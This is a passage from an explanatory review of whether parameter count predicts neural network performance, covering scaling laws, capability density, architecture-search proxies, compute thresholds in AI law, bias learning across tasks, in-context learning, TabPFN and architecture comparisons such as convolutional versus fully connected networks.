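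Other work has found similar differences between architectures. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* describes how performance changes as the norm of the weights grows. These scaling laws have the same form across several architectures and datasets, but their exponents vary. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compares image networks by how closely their internal activity matches that of the primate visual system. Fully convolutional networks matched it well even before training. Less constrained designs needed far more training data to catch up, but the differences shrank with enough data. These results concern resemblance to brains and may not hold for accuracy.

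Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, generated 3,028 architectures from unusual ways of multiplying arrays of numbers. One has five layers and outperforms MobileNetV2, a 30-layer image classifier designed for efficiency, with a tenth as many parameters. This example shows that two families of architectures can need very different numbers of parameters to perform similarly, but because it was selected from thousands, it does not show that small networks usually outperform larger ones.

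Small experiments may also fail to show an architecture's advantage. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model in a training run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵.

### Better data and training

Even within one broad family, the constants in a scaling law change as developers improve their data and methods. Patel and Han (2026) measured how much in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a language model and one public collection of text. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and text, then tested them on ten benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

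At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, they found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient. Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If D grows in proportion to N, 44 times the computation is enough to train a model nearly seven times as large. By this estimate, a model from 2019 would need almost seven times as many parameters as one from 2025 to get the same score.

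All of these models were small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large ones. They also think better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, rather than because they improved efficiency.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tracks this change in terms of parameters. It defines a language model's capability density as its ability per parameter, relative to a set of reference models. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion, its density is 3. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports the main result, which is that the highest density across 29 open base models doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 12 each year.

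That rate is probably too fast to describe typical models. Li gives the common example of a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That tenfold reduction in about three years means density doubled every 11 months. The fitted trend follows the densest model at each date, so ordinary models can lag well behind it. The trend also depends on the benchmarks, because *Densing Law of LLMs* has no absolute scale of ability.

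Kaplan led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He has published evidence from the company's training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

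Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3, a model trained to reason, but scored 137 while o3 scored 149. Even a scaling law that predicted these losses perfectly would not have predicted the differences in capability.

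Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms and concludes that training computation is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

### Facts that a model has to store

Size predicts performance well, even across model families, when the task is to recall facts that a model cannot work out. Li wrote 1,400 questions about such facts, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened, at seven levels of obscurity. Li tested 93 models from 19 developers, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which accounted for 91% of the variation.

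The fit is less precise than that figure suggests, because the largest model is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest. When Li used accuracy to estimate a model's size, the 90% interval ran from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. The choice of questions may also have improved the fit. Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours questions on which stronger models do better.

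Factual recall at a given model size did not measurably improve over time, unlike scores on reasoning tests. If capability density had risen for facts as *Densing Law of LLMs* describes, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, it rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero.

Li argues that better methods can compress a skill but not an arbitrary fact. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, recording the right one takes about nine bits, however good the training is. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model can store facts even when the router seldom selects it, so total parameter count predicted these models' accuracy better than active count did, accounting for 67% of the variation against 41%.

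This is strong evidence that parameter count measures storage, as the experiments with random strings also showed, but weaker evidence about generalisation. A model can give the opening year of an obscure museum only if that year was in its training data, so these questions test recall rather than inference about new cases.

### Parameter count in architecture search

Architecture search automatically selects a network design from a large set of candidates, called a search space. Training every candidate takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for zero-cost proxies, which are scores calculated in seconds from an untrained network. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) compared 13 of them, including parameter count, on 28 combinations of search space and task. They note that in most settings, earlier studies had found parameter count and the number of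 operations competitive with every other proxy. In their own tests, the number of operations was one of the two best proxies overall. Its correlation with parameter count was at least 0.99 in the two search spaces for which they list it.

How well parameter count predicts accuracy depends on the search space. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.47 in the NAS-Bench-301 search space but 0.09 in NAS-Bench-101. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the relationship follows a straight line, so a few networks that fail badly can lower them.

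A rank correlation compares only the order of the networks. Peng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*, calculated rank correlations for 500 small Transformers on GLUE:

| Proxy | Rank correlation with GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Distinct activation patterns (their own proxy) | 0.711 |
| Attention confidence | 0.666 |
| Parameter count | 0.653 |
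| Number of operations | 0.652 |
| Synaptic saliency | 0.177 |
| Jacobian score | 0.016 |

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.653 means that parameter count orders about 73% of pairs of networks correctly. The best proxy, which counts the different patterns of activity that a batch of inputs produces across a network's units, orders about 76% correctly.

One likely reason for this success is how researchers build search spaces. In NAS-Bench-201, each network repeats a small block called a cell. The cell has six connections, and each can be a 3 by 3 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution, an averaging step, a direct copy or nothing, which makes 5⁶ = 15,625 designs. With 16 channels, a 3 by 3 convolution has 2,304 weights and a 1 by 1 convolution has 256, while the other three options have none. The parameter count therefore depends mostly on how many 3 by 3 convolutions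 the cell contains. Krishnakumar and colleagues found that networks with more convolutions relative to averaging steps tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.36 in this space and 0.45 in NAS-Bench-301. Peng and colleagues add that repeating a cell many times may make performance rise more evenly with size.

Size can rank networks correctly on several tasks only if those tasks favour the same networks. Peng and colleagues found that most of the GLUE tasks do. The exception was RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has only a few thousand labelled examples. Its ranking of the 500 networks agreed only weakly with the others, and it was also the task on which their own label-free proxy did poorly. Similarly, Krishnakumar and colleagues found that in one search space, all the proxies did poorly on average at predicting which networks would be good at reconstructing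 an image or working out the layout of a room.

Parameter count can therefore be a useful first filter in a search space where larger networks tend to have more useful operations and the same networks tend to do best across tasks. A researcher can check both conditions by training a sample of the candidates.

### Size and computation in law

Lawmakers want to identify general-purpose AI models without testing each one on every possible task, and size is easy to check. Recital 98 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, states that models with at least a billion parameters "should be considered to display significant generality" if developers have trained them on a large amount of data using self-supervision, such as predicting the next token.

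The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 use computation instead. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission describes this threshold as roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the 6ND formula, such a model would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio often associated with Hoffmann and colleagues, its training would take only about 10²⁰ operations, far below the threshold.

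Neither test relies on size alone. The recital also requires broad training, and the guidelines exclude a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, even if its training exceeded the threshold. These conditions provide information about Q that size does not, since a chess program with a billion parameters is no more general than a smaller one. Among models trained to predict text from all over the internet, a size threshold is a reasonable filter, because the models have similar architectures and their data covers many kinds of problem.

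Laws use higher thresholds to identify the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. Both thresholds become less reliable as algorithms improve, because a newer model below a threshold can match older models above it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models.

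In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the low figures for Claude bad news for any international agreement to monitor large computing clusters. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its 2026 models, so the largest may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

McCandlish wants regulation to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs. Kaplan likewise proposes that developers test the capabilities of finished models and let independent evaluators see how those models work, instead of relying on any single number.

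## Learning a bias from many problems

Parameter count is at best an indirect guide to how well a learner will do on a task distribution Q. A more direct approach is to collect some problems from Q and use them to choose or train the learner.

Baxter worked out how many problems this takes. In his model, the learner receives training sets for T problems, drawn independently from Q, with n examples of each. It also has a family of hypothesis classes, and it must pick one class from the family to use on all its future problems. The ideal choice is the class H with the lowest value of

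er_Q(H) = the average, over problems from Q, of the lowest error that any function in H achieves.

Suppose the family contains the threshold and parity classes on three-bit inputs, and Q gives majority a probability of 75% and three-bit XOR 25%. The threshold class has zero error on majority and 25% error on XOR, and the parity class has the reverse, so er_Q is 6.25% for the threshold class and 18.75% for the parity class.

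The learner does not know Q, so it has to rely on an estimate, êr(H). It finds the function in H that best fits each training set and averages the T training errors. Baxter proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every class in the family satisfies

er_Q(H) ≤ êr(H) + ε,

provided that T and n are both at least 64/ε² and that

T ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C₁/δ) and n ≥ (256/(Tε²)) ln(8C₂/δ).

C₁ is the number of classes needed to represent the whole family. One class can represent another if their lowest errors differ little on average, whatever Q is. C₂ is the corresponding number for lists of T functions, one per problem, where all the functions in a list come from the same class.

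The theorem therefore depends on capacity again, but on the capacity of a family of classes. This has the same limitation as the VC dimension. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on Q, so the theorem limits how far results on the training problems can differ from results on new problems drawn from Q, but it does not guarantee that any class in the family suits Q. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's "hyper-bias". The theorem's constants are also very conservative. Under its formula, choosing between just two classes, with a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, requires about 148,000 problems.

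The bound is more useful for its general form, which Baxter works out for neural networks that share features. One set of W weights turns each input into k features, and each problem then has its own small output layer on top. For a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per problem is at most of order

k + W/T.

With 10,000 shared weights and 10 features, and leaving out constant factors, this is about 10,010 examples for a single problem, 110 each for 100 problems and 20 each for 1,000. Once the features are known, a new problem needs only about 10. The parameter count W still matters, but the examples needed to learn the shared weights are spread across the problems. However, guaranteeing that the features work on new problems requires the number of problems, T, to be at least of order W. Baxter mentions an experiment in which he and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400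 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 others.

The guarantee also covers only the average across problems. If the lowest error achievable within the chosen class averages 2%, up to one new problem in five could still have a lowest error of 10% or more. The theorem assumes future problems come from the same Q, so it does not answer the objection that past problems alone cannot justify a bias.

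### Learning a function from a prompt

In Baxter's model, the learner still has to fit a function to each new problem. Large language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) studied this ability in transformers trained only on mathematical functions.

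Each training prompt used a random linear function of 20 variables and a series of random inputs. The prompt listed the inputs with their correct outputs, and the transformer had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it. Training minimised the average over n of R(A, Q, n), the squared error across problems. The trained transformer, with its weights fixed, is the learner A.

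On new linear functions, the transformer had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error after 20. Even the closest of the 32 million functions the transformer had seen in training would have given an error of about 0.2, so it was not simply looking up a similar one.

The researchers then trained transformers on three other kinds of function:

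| Training functions | Examples in prompt | Transformer's error | Error of a standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, only 3 of 20 variables matter | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso) |
| Decision trees of depth 4 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost) |
| Networks with one hidden layer | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (gradient descent) |

XGBoost, a widely used form of boosting, was at a disadvantage because the target trees used only the sign of each variable, a fact the transformer could learn in training. When XGBoost was given the signs directly, its error fell to 0.31.

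The transformer trained on networks could also learn linear functions, but its error after 20 examples was 0.34, compared with 0.02 for the one trained on linear functions. Both had the same architecture, with 9.5 million parameters, and were tested on the same targets, so the difference came from the functions used in training.

Tripling the size of the inputs raised the learned procedure's error after 40 examples from 0.0006 to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have made no errors.

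### How many training tasks it takes

A transformer trained on only a few functions could do well in training by memorising them. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of distinct functions while keeping the total number of training prompts fixed. They used noisy linear functions of eight variables and compared the transformer's predictions with those of two ideal methods. The first averages the training functions, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt, and is the best method for the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, which is the best method when the function can be any linear function drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

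With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did poorly on new functions. With more, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers placed the threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ functions, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000. Training on more prompts from the same functions made the transformer more like the memorising method below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of variables doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32.

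A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions, so with 2¹³ functions, more training moves the small model towards the general method and the larger model away from it. Making the small model wider or deeper raised its threshold, although making the larger model wider had no effect. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made performance worse.

Later work suggests that a single threshold is too simple. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that, in three kinds of task, a transformer trained on an intermediate number of tasks could first learn the general method and then lose it. The paper explains this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. When there are many tasks, the general method is simpler than memorising them, but memorising eventually fits the training tasks better. A formula based on this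 trade-off, with three fitted constants, closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two thresholds. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The transformer can predict the next state in a new chain by counting which states have followed the current one so far. For a chain it was trained on, it can also identify the chain and use the probabilities it has stored.

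| Number of training chains | Behaviour on new chains |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Never learns the counting method |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns it, then loses it with enough training |
| Above about 7,000 | Learns it and keeps it |

The lower threshold depends on whether the counting method or memorisation develops faster. Making the counting method develop more slowly, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of each chain raised the threshold tenfold. Song and Ye's experiments with remainder arithmetic suggested that the relative speed of memorising and generalising matters there too.

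The upper threshold appears to depend on the network's capacity. In a simplified version of the network, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves stored probabilities cut this threshold by a factor of ten. A larger network can therefore need more training tasks before its generalisation is permanent. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how long memorisation took with fewer chains, and a different extrapolation gave about 5,000.

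The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents linear functions as directions from the centre of a sphere and trains transformers only on directions within a chosen angle of one pole. Once this angle reached about 120 degrees, the transformers could handle functions near the opposite pole, regardless of the number of variables.

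More varied training can make performance worse. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression when the training and test tasks come from different distributions. Adding training tasks lowers the error when the two distributions are well aligned, but can raise it when the test tasks depend mainly on directions that are weak in the training tasks. The paper's measure of alignment also predicted the performance of ordinary transformers. Training on the same distribution as the test tasks was not always best.

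Recent theory for transformers separates two sources of error, much as Baxter's bound does. In *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) prove a bound in which the number of training tasks and prompt length have separate effects. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) points out that more training tasks can make it easier to select a good procedure, but the examples in the prompt are still the only information about a new function.

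### TabPFN

TabPFN applies this approach to tables of data, such as patient records or loan applications. It is a transformer that reads a whole training table and a set of new rows, then predicts the missing column of the new rows without changing its weights. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that TabPFN's developers choose a distribution over problems, generate artificial datasets from it and train the network to predict values held out from each dataset. With enough training, the network approximates the best possible prediction for that distribution. TabPFN's inductive bias therefore comes largely from the distribution Q, which people wrote as a computer program.

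The first version, from 2022, used two kinds of random generator, neural networks with random weights and structural causal models. A structural causal model calculates each variable from some of the others plus random noise, and a random selection of these variables becomes the columns of the table. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists only causal models for the main versions from TabPFNv2 to TabPFN-3, while a variant, Real-TabPFN, continues training on real tables.

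The latest version is from September 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's own technical report, describes new artificial data with more columns, more categories per column and groups of rows that appear only in the test set. It also gives the size of each version:

| Version | Parameters | Maximum rows | Maximum columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 26 million | 1,000 | 100 |
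| TabPFN-v2 | 7 million (classification), 11 million (regression) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-3 | 53 million (classification), 58 million (regression) | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 220 million | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The second version could handle ten times as many rows as the first with less than half as many parameters. Later versions got larger as they improved, but their artificial data, architecture and input encoding also changed, so comparing these releases does not separate the effect of size from that of a better Q.

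For years, the standard choice for tabular data was gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, tuned separately for each dataset. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, every method in the top ten is now either a model like TabPFN or a system that tunes and combines many models. TabPFN-3.5 takes a fifth of the time of one such system, AutoGluon 1.6 in its "extreme" setting, and leads it by 130 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. It also ranks first on TALENT, which has 300 datasets.

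The advantage is less consistent on harder data. BeyondArena includes tables of up to a million rows, and it also tests models on rows from a later period or an unfamiliar group, such as another hospital. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, ahead of tuned trees, but Prior Labs reports that tuned neural networks still do best on large tables and on rows from later periods or new groups. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best alternatives for later periods and new groups too. For some tables with groups, the TabPFN models were also given the group labels, which departs slightly from the benchmark's current procedure.

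In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the previous version, TabPFN-3, scored lower than XGBoost, a tree-based method, on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 to 0.819) and eICU (0.759 to 0.792). It scored higher than XGBoost on smaller datasets about diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885). A version reduced to half of its 24 layers scored within 0.003 of the full model on all eight datasets in the comparison, so much of the model's depth contributed little to these predictions.

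### Measuring inductive bias in bits

These experiments compare biases by their effects on error. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, tried to measure how much bias a task requires. They start with a very broad set of functions and ask what proportion of those that fit the training data also do well on new data. The required bias is

I = −log₂ P(test error is at most ε, given that the function fits the training data).

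If one function in 1,024 that fits the data also generalises, the task requires 10 bits of bias.

Suppose, for example, that the target is majority on three-bit inputs, the learner has seen every label except those of 110 and 111, and ε is zero. Four of the 256 possible functions fit the six labels, and only majority is always right, so the task requires 2 bits. If the starting set contains only threshold functions, just two functions fit, so the task requires 1 bit and the choice of starting set supplies the other.

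Nobody can count the functions for real tasks, so the researchers derived an upper bound on the bias a task requires. The calculation relies on strong simplifying assumptions, such as treating each class of images as a sphere with the same number of dimensions as the variation in the data. The bound grows exponentially with this number of dimensions, but only polynomially with the level of detail in each dimension. By this measure, ImageNet requires more bias than CIFAR-10, which requires more than MNIST. Learning new categories of simple images from a few examples can require more bias than classifying complex photographs with plenty of data. Adding random noise to the inputs can also greatly increase the bias required. The estimates are meant to show broad trends, not precise values.

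A year later, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, replaced the bound with a direct estimate. They sample many functions that fit the training data, either by training networks from random starts or by drawing functions from a Gaussian process, and measure each one's test error. Functions with very low error are usually too rare to appear in the sample, so they fit a curve, a scaled chi-squared distribution with three adjustable numbers, to the errors they do observe and use its lower tail to estimate how rare a given low error is.

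The same method measures how much bias an architecture supplies. If a trained network has a test error of 5% on a task, the bias it supplies is the number of bits needed to reach 5% on that task. By this measure, neural networks supply far more bias than other flexible models. In the 2023 experiments, some vision transformers supplied more bias on ImageNet than convolutional networks did, although transformers arguably place fewer restrictions on the functions they can express.

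The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve in a region with few or no observations. As in the three-bit example, it also depends on the starting distribution over functions, so a general set of neural networks and a set of convolutional networks give different estimates for the same task.

For a single task and starting distribution, a lower test error always means more supplied bias, so the measure ranks architectures in the same order as test error does. It also provides a scale for comparing tasks. But the number of bits an architecture supplies on photographs does not determine how many it would supply on tables or text.

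## Choosing an architecture for the problems it will face

The right architecture can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, even when another architecture can express the same function. Li, Zhang and Arora proved this for one problem in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2020). The input is a list of d random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The label is positive if the squares of the first half of the numbers add up to more than the squares of the second half, and negative otherwise.

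A two-layer convolutional network can learn this target to any chosen accuracy from a number of examples that does not depend on d. It can square every number, add up each half and learn only how to weigh the two totals. A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function, but with standard training it needs a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d² to get below a certain fixed error.

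The d² requirement applies to fully connected networks of every width and depth, including small ones, so the convolutional network's advantage does not come from having fewer weights.

Li and colleagues also trained networks on 32 by 32 colour images, labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares. Convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones on both random images and CIFAR-10 photographs. The three-layer convolutional network had about 1,260 weights and the fully connected network it was compared with had about 131 million, so the experiment alone could not rule out size as the explanation, but the theorem does.

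### How symmetry costs examples

The fully connected network needs so many examples because its training procedure treats all rotations of the inputs alike. Suppose we train one copy of the network on the original inputs and another on inputs rotated in d-dimensional space, and we rotate the second copy's test inputs in the same way. Each first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which stays the same if the inputs and weights rotate together. When the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve, every rotation of them is equally likely. Gradient descent then changes the first-layer weights by adding multiples of the training inputs, so these changes rotate too. The two networks therefore have the same chance of making any given prediction, and the learner does exactly as well on a rotated target as on the original.

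To learn the original target, the learner must therefore be able to learn every rotated version of it. A rotation changes this target when it mixes the two halves of the input. It can do this through (d/2)² independent angles, one for each pair of numbers from different halves, which comes to 250,000 angles for an input of d = 1,000 numbers. Finding them all to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of 250,000 bits of information, and each label supplies at most one bit.

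A simpler problem shows the same effect. Each input has 1,000 numbers, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1 and equals the label. A learner with the rotation symmetry can use a new input only through its products with the training inputs. If the non-zero number is in a position that no training example used, all these products are zero and the learner can only guess. With fewer than 500 examples, this happens at least half the time, so the error is at least 25%. A learner that gives every position the same weight needs only one example.

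Some training algorithms have less symmetry. Adam, for example, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry under rotation, but the order of the inputs still makes no difference. For this case, Li and colleagues use a row of d black pixels containing two white ones, which are either next to each other or one pixel apart. Any learner that ignores the order of the pixels needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its expected error to 25%, or 100 examples for a row of 1,000 pixels. A convolutional learner needs seven examples for a 95% chance of making no errors, however long the row is.

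If someone rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random order, the fully connected learner would do exactly as well as before. The convolutional learner would lose its advantage, because the two white pixels would no longer be close together.

### Sequences longer than those in training

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, compared architectures on 15 tasks that require turning one sequence of symbols into another. The Chomsky hierarchy, from the theory of computation, ranks such tasks by the kind of memory they require. The easiest need only a fixed amount of memory, however long the sequence is. Harder ones need a stack, which gives access only to the last item stored, and the hardest need a tape, which gives access to every item.

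The researchers trained 20,910 models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. They compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers), a transformer, and recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. The scores below are the best run's percentage of correct output symbols, and they count a task as solved at 90%. Guessing gives 20% on bucket sort and 50% on the other three tasks.

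| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (fixed memory) | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string (stack) | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate a string (tape) | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Bucket sort (tape or counters) | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Tasks solved, out of 15 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 11 |

The network with a tape solved the most tasks, but the LSTM and the transformer beat it on bucket sort, which they can do by counting how often each symbol occurs. Some architectures could fit the training sequences perfectly but still failed on longer ones, even with much more data and training time, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failures.

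Transformers probably failed because of how they represent position. They add a position code to each symbol, and sequences longer than those in training include codes that were never used in training. On the string-reversal task, activity in the first layer looked similar for sequences of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for sequences of 150. Delétang and colleagues tried five versions of the transformer, including one without position codes, and reported the best result.

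These results concern a change in the inputs, and the researchers note that transformers can learn complex patterns when input length stays fixed. The best of ten runs shows whether an architecture can find the right procedure, but not how reliably it does so. A different training method might succeed where theirs failed.

### XOR of every bit or of a few

Whether a transformer or an LSTM generalises better can also depend on the target function when every input has the same length. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained both on 30,000 random strings of 40 bits. When the target was the XOR of all 40 bits, LSTMs learned it easily and transformers struggled. When the target was the XOR of just four of the bits, transformers learned it, while LSTMs got every training label right but scored barely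 above 50% on new strings.

A recurrent network can compute the XOR of all the bits in its input by reading them in turn and switching between two states at each 1. To compute the XOR of four particular bits, it must also track its position, whereas attention can pick out the four positions directly. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons may have overestimated LSTMs by using tasks that suited them.

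The transformers also classified new strings perfectly when trained with 5% to 20% of the labels flipped, although some began to fit the false labels if training went on long enough. They could learn the four-bit XOR from as few as 2,500 examples, but with 1,000 they overfitted in every run.

The two targets differ in sensitivity, which is the chance that flipping one random bit changes the output. Sensitivity is 100% for the XOR of all 40 bits and 10% for the XOR of four. Transformers tend to produce less sensitive functions than LSTMs do, both with random weights and after training to fit random labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues say that this tendency does not directly explain the results, and that they do not know exactly why LSTMs overfit.

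The difference between transformers and LSTMs depends on the details of the problem. On 20-bit strings, both could learn both kinds of XOR. When the strings varied in length, the two did about equally well on related tasks. On two collections of real text labelled as positive or negative in sentiment, transformers did not learn less sensitive functions than LSTMs did.

Fully connected networks also have trouble with sensitive targets. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) prove that a noisy form of gradient descent does little better than chance when training these networks on very sensitive targets, unless the network or the number of training steps is very large. They assume that the starting weights do not favour any particular input, and that the input has as many irrelevant bits as relevant ones.

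More recent theory helps explain the transformer's side of the comparison. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, write the target as a weighted sum of parity functions. If there are w functions in the sum and each involves D bits, the main sharpness term in their error bound grows as wD³. wD³ is 64 for the XOR of four bits and 64,000 for the XOR of 40 bits. A transformer may therefore be able to express a function but not to learn it from a reasonable number of examples.

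The bound assumes that training finds weights whose norm and sharpness are no greater than those of a transformer Lintilhac and Shaikh construct by hand. The networks they trained met this condition easily. For a sum of ten two-bit parities on 20-bit inputs, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 examples if they estimate one part of it by experiment. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, but only about a million different inputs are possible.

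Changing the form of the output can make parity much easier for a transformer. If the model writes down the running result after each bit, an approach known as chain of thought, each step combines only two bits. Lintilhac and Shaikh's bound for parity then grows linearly with input length instead of exponentially.

### Learning an activation function for each task

A network's activation function, such as ReLU or tanh, determines how each unit responds to its input. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) followed up their work on networks with random weights with *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, in which they searched for the best activation function for each task. They represented the function by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. At each step of the search, they trained a new network from random weights, measured its error on held-out data and adjusted the heights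 to reduce that error. They then fixed the function and trained networks with it in the normal way.

On four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions classified images hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that is already popular. By trial and error, researchers seem to have found activation functions that suit image classification.

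The results changed when Teney and colleagues used the same images but had networks predict the class number as a quantity, so that an output of 6.8 counts as class 7. The task is artificial, but it requires functions with sharper changes. The networks below all have four hidden layers and differ only in their activation function. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Activation function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
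|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on MNIST | 79.7 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 18.2 |
| Learned on Fashion-MNIST | 64.3 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Learned on SVHN | 61.0 | 73.2 | 54.1 | 19.2 |
| Learned on CIFAR-10 | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

The function learned on SVHN outperforms ReLU by 11 points on house numbers but does worse than it by almost 16 points on MNIST. Learning one function for all four datasets gives an average gain of only 0.4 points.

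Sharing an activation function works better when the tasks are more alike. On 22 small arithmetic tasks, such as addition with remainders, networks with ReLU averaged 19.9% accuracy. Learning a separate activation function for each task raised this to 54.0%, and learning one function for all 22 raised it to 61.5%.

The researchers also tested 16 tabular datasets, on which ordinary fully connected networks generally did worse than boosted decision trees. Learned activation functions closed the gap. The most accurate networks had learned simple functions on some of these datasets and complex ones on others, so knowing that data is tabular is not enough to determine the right bias.

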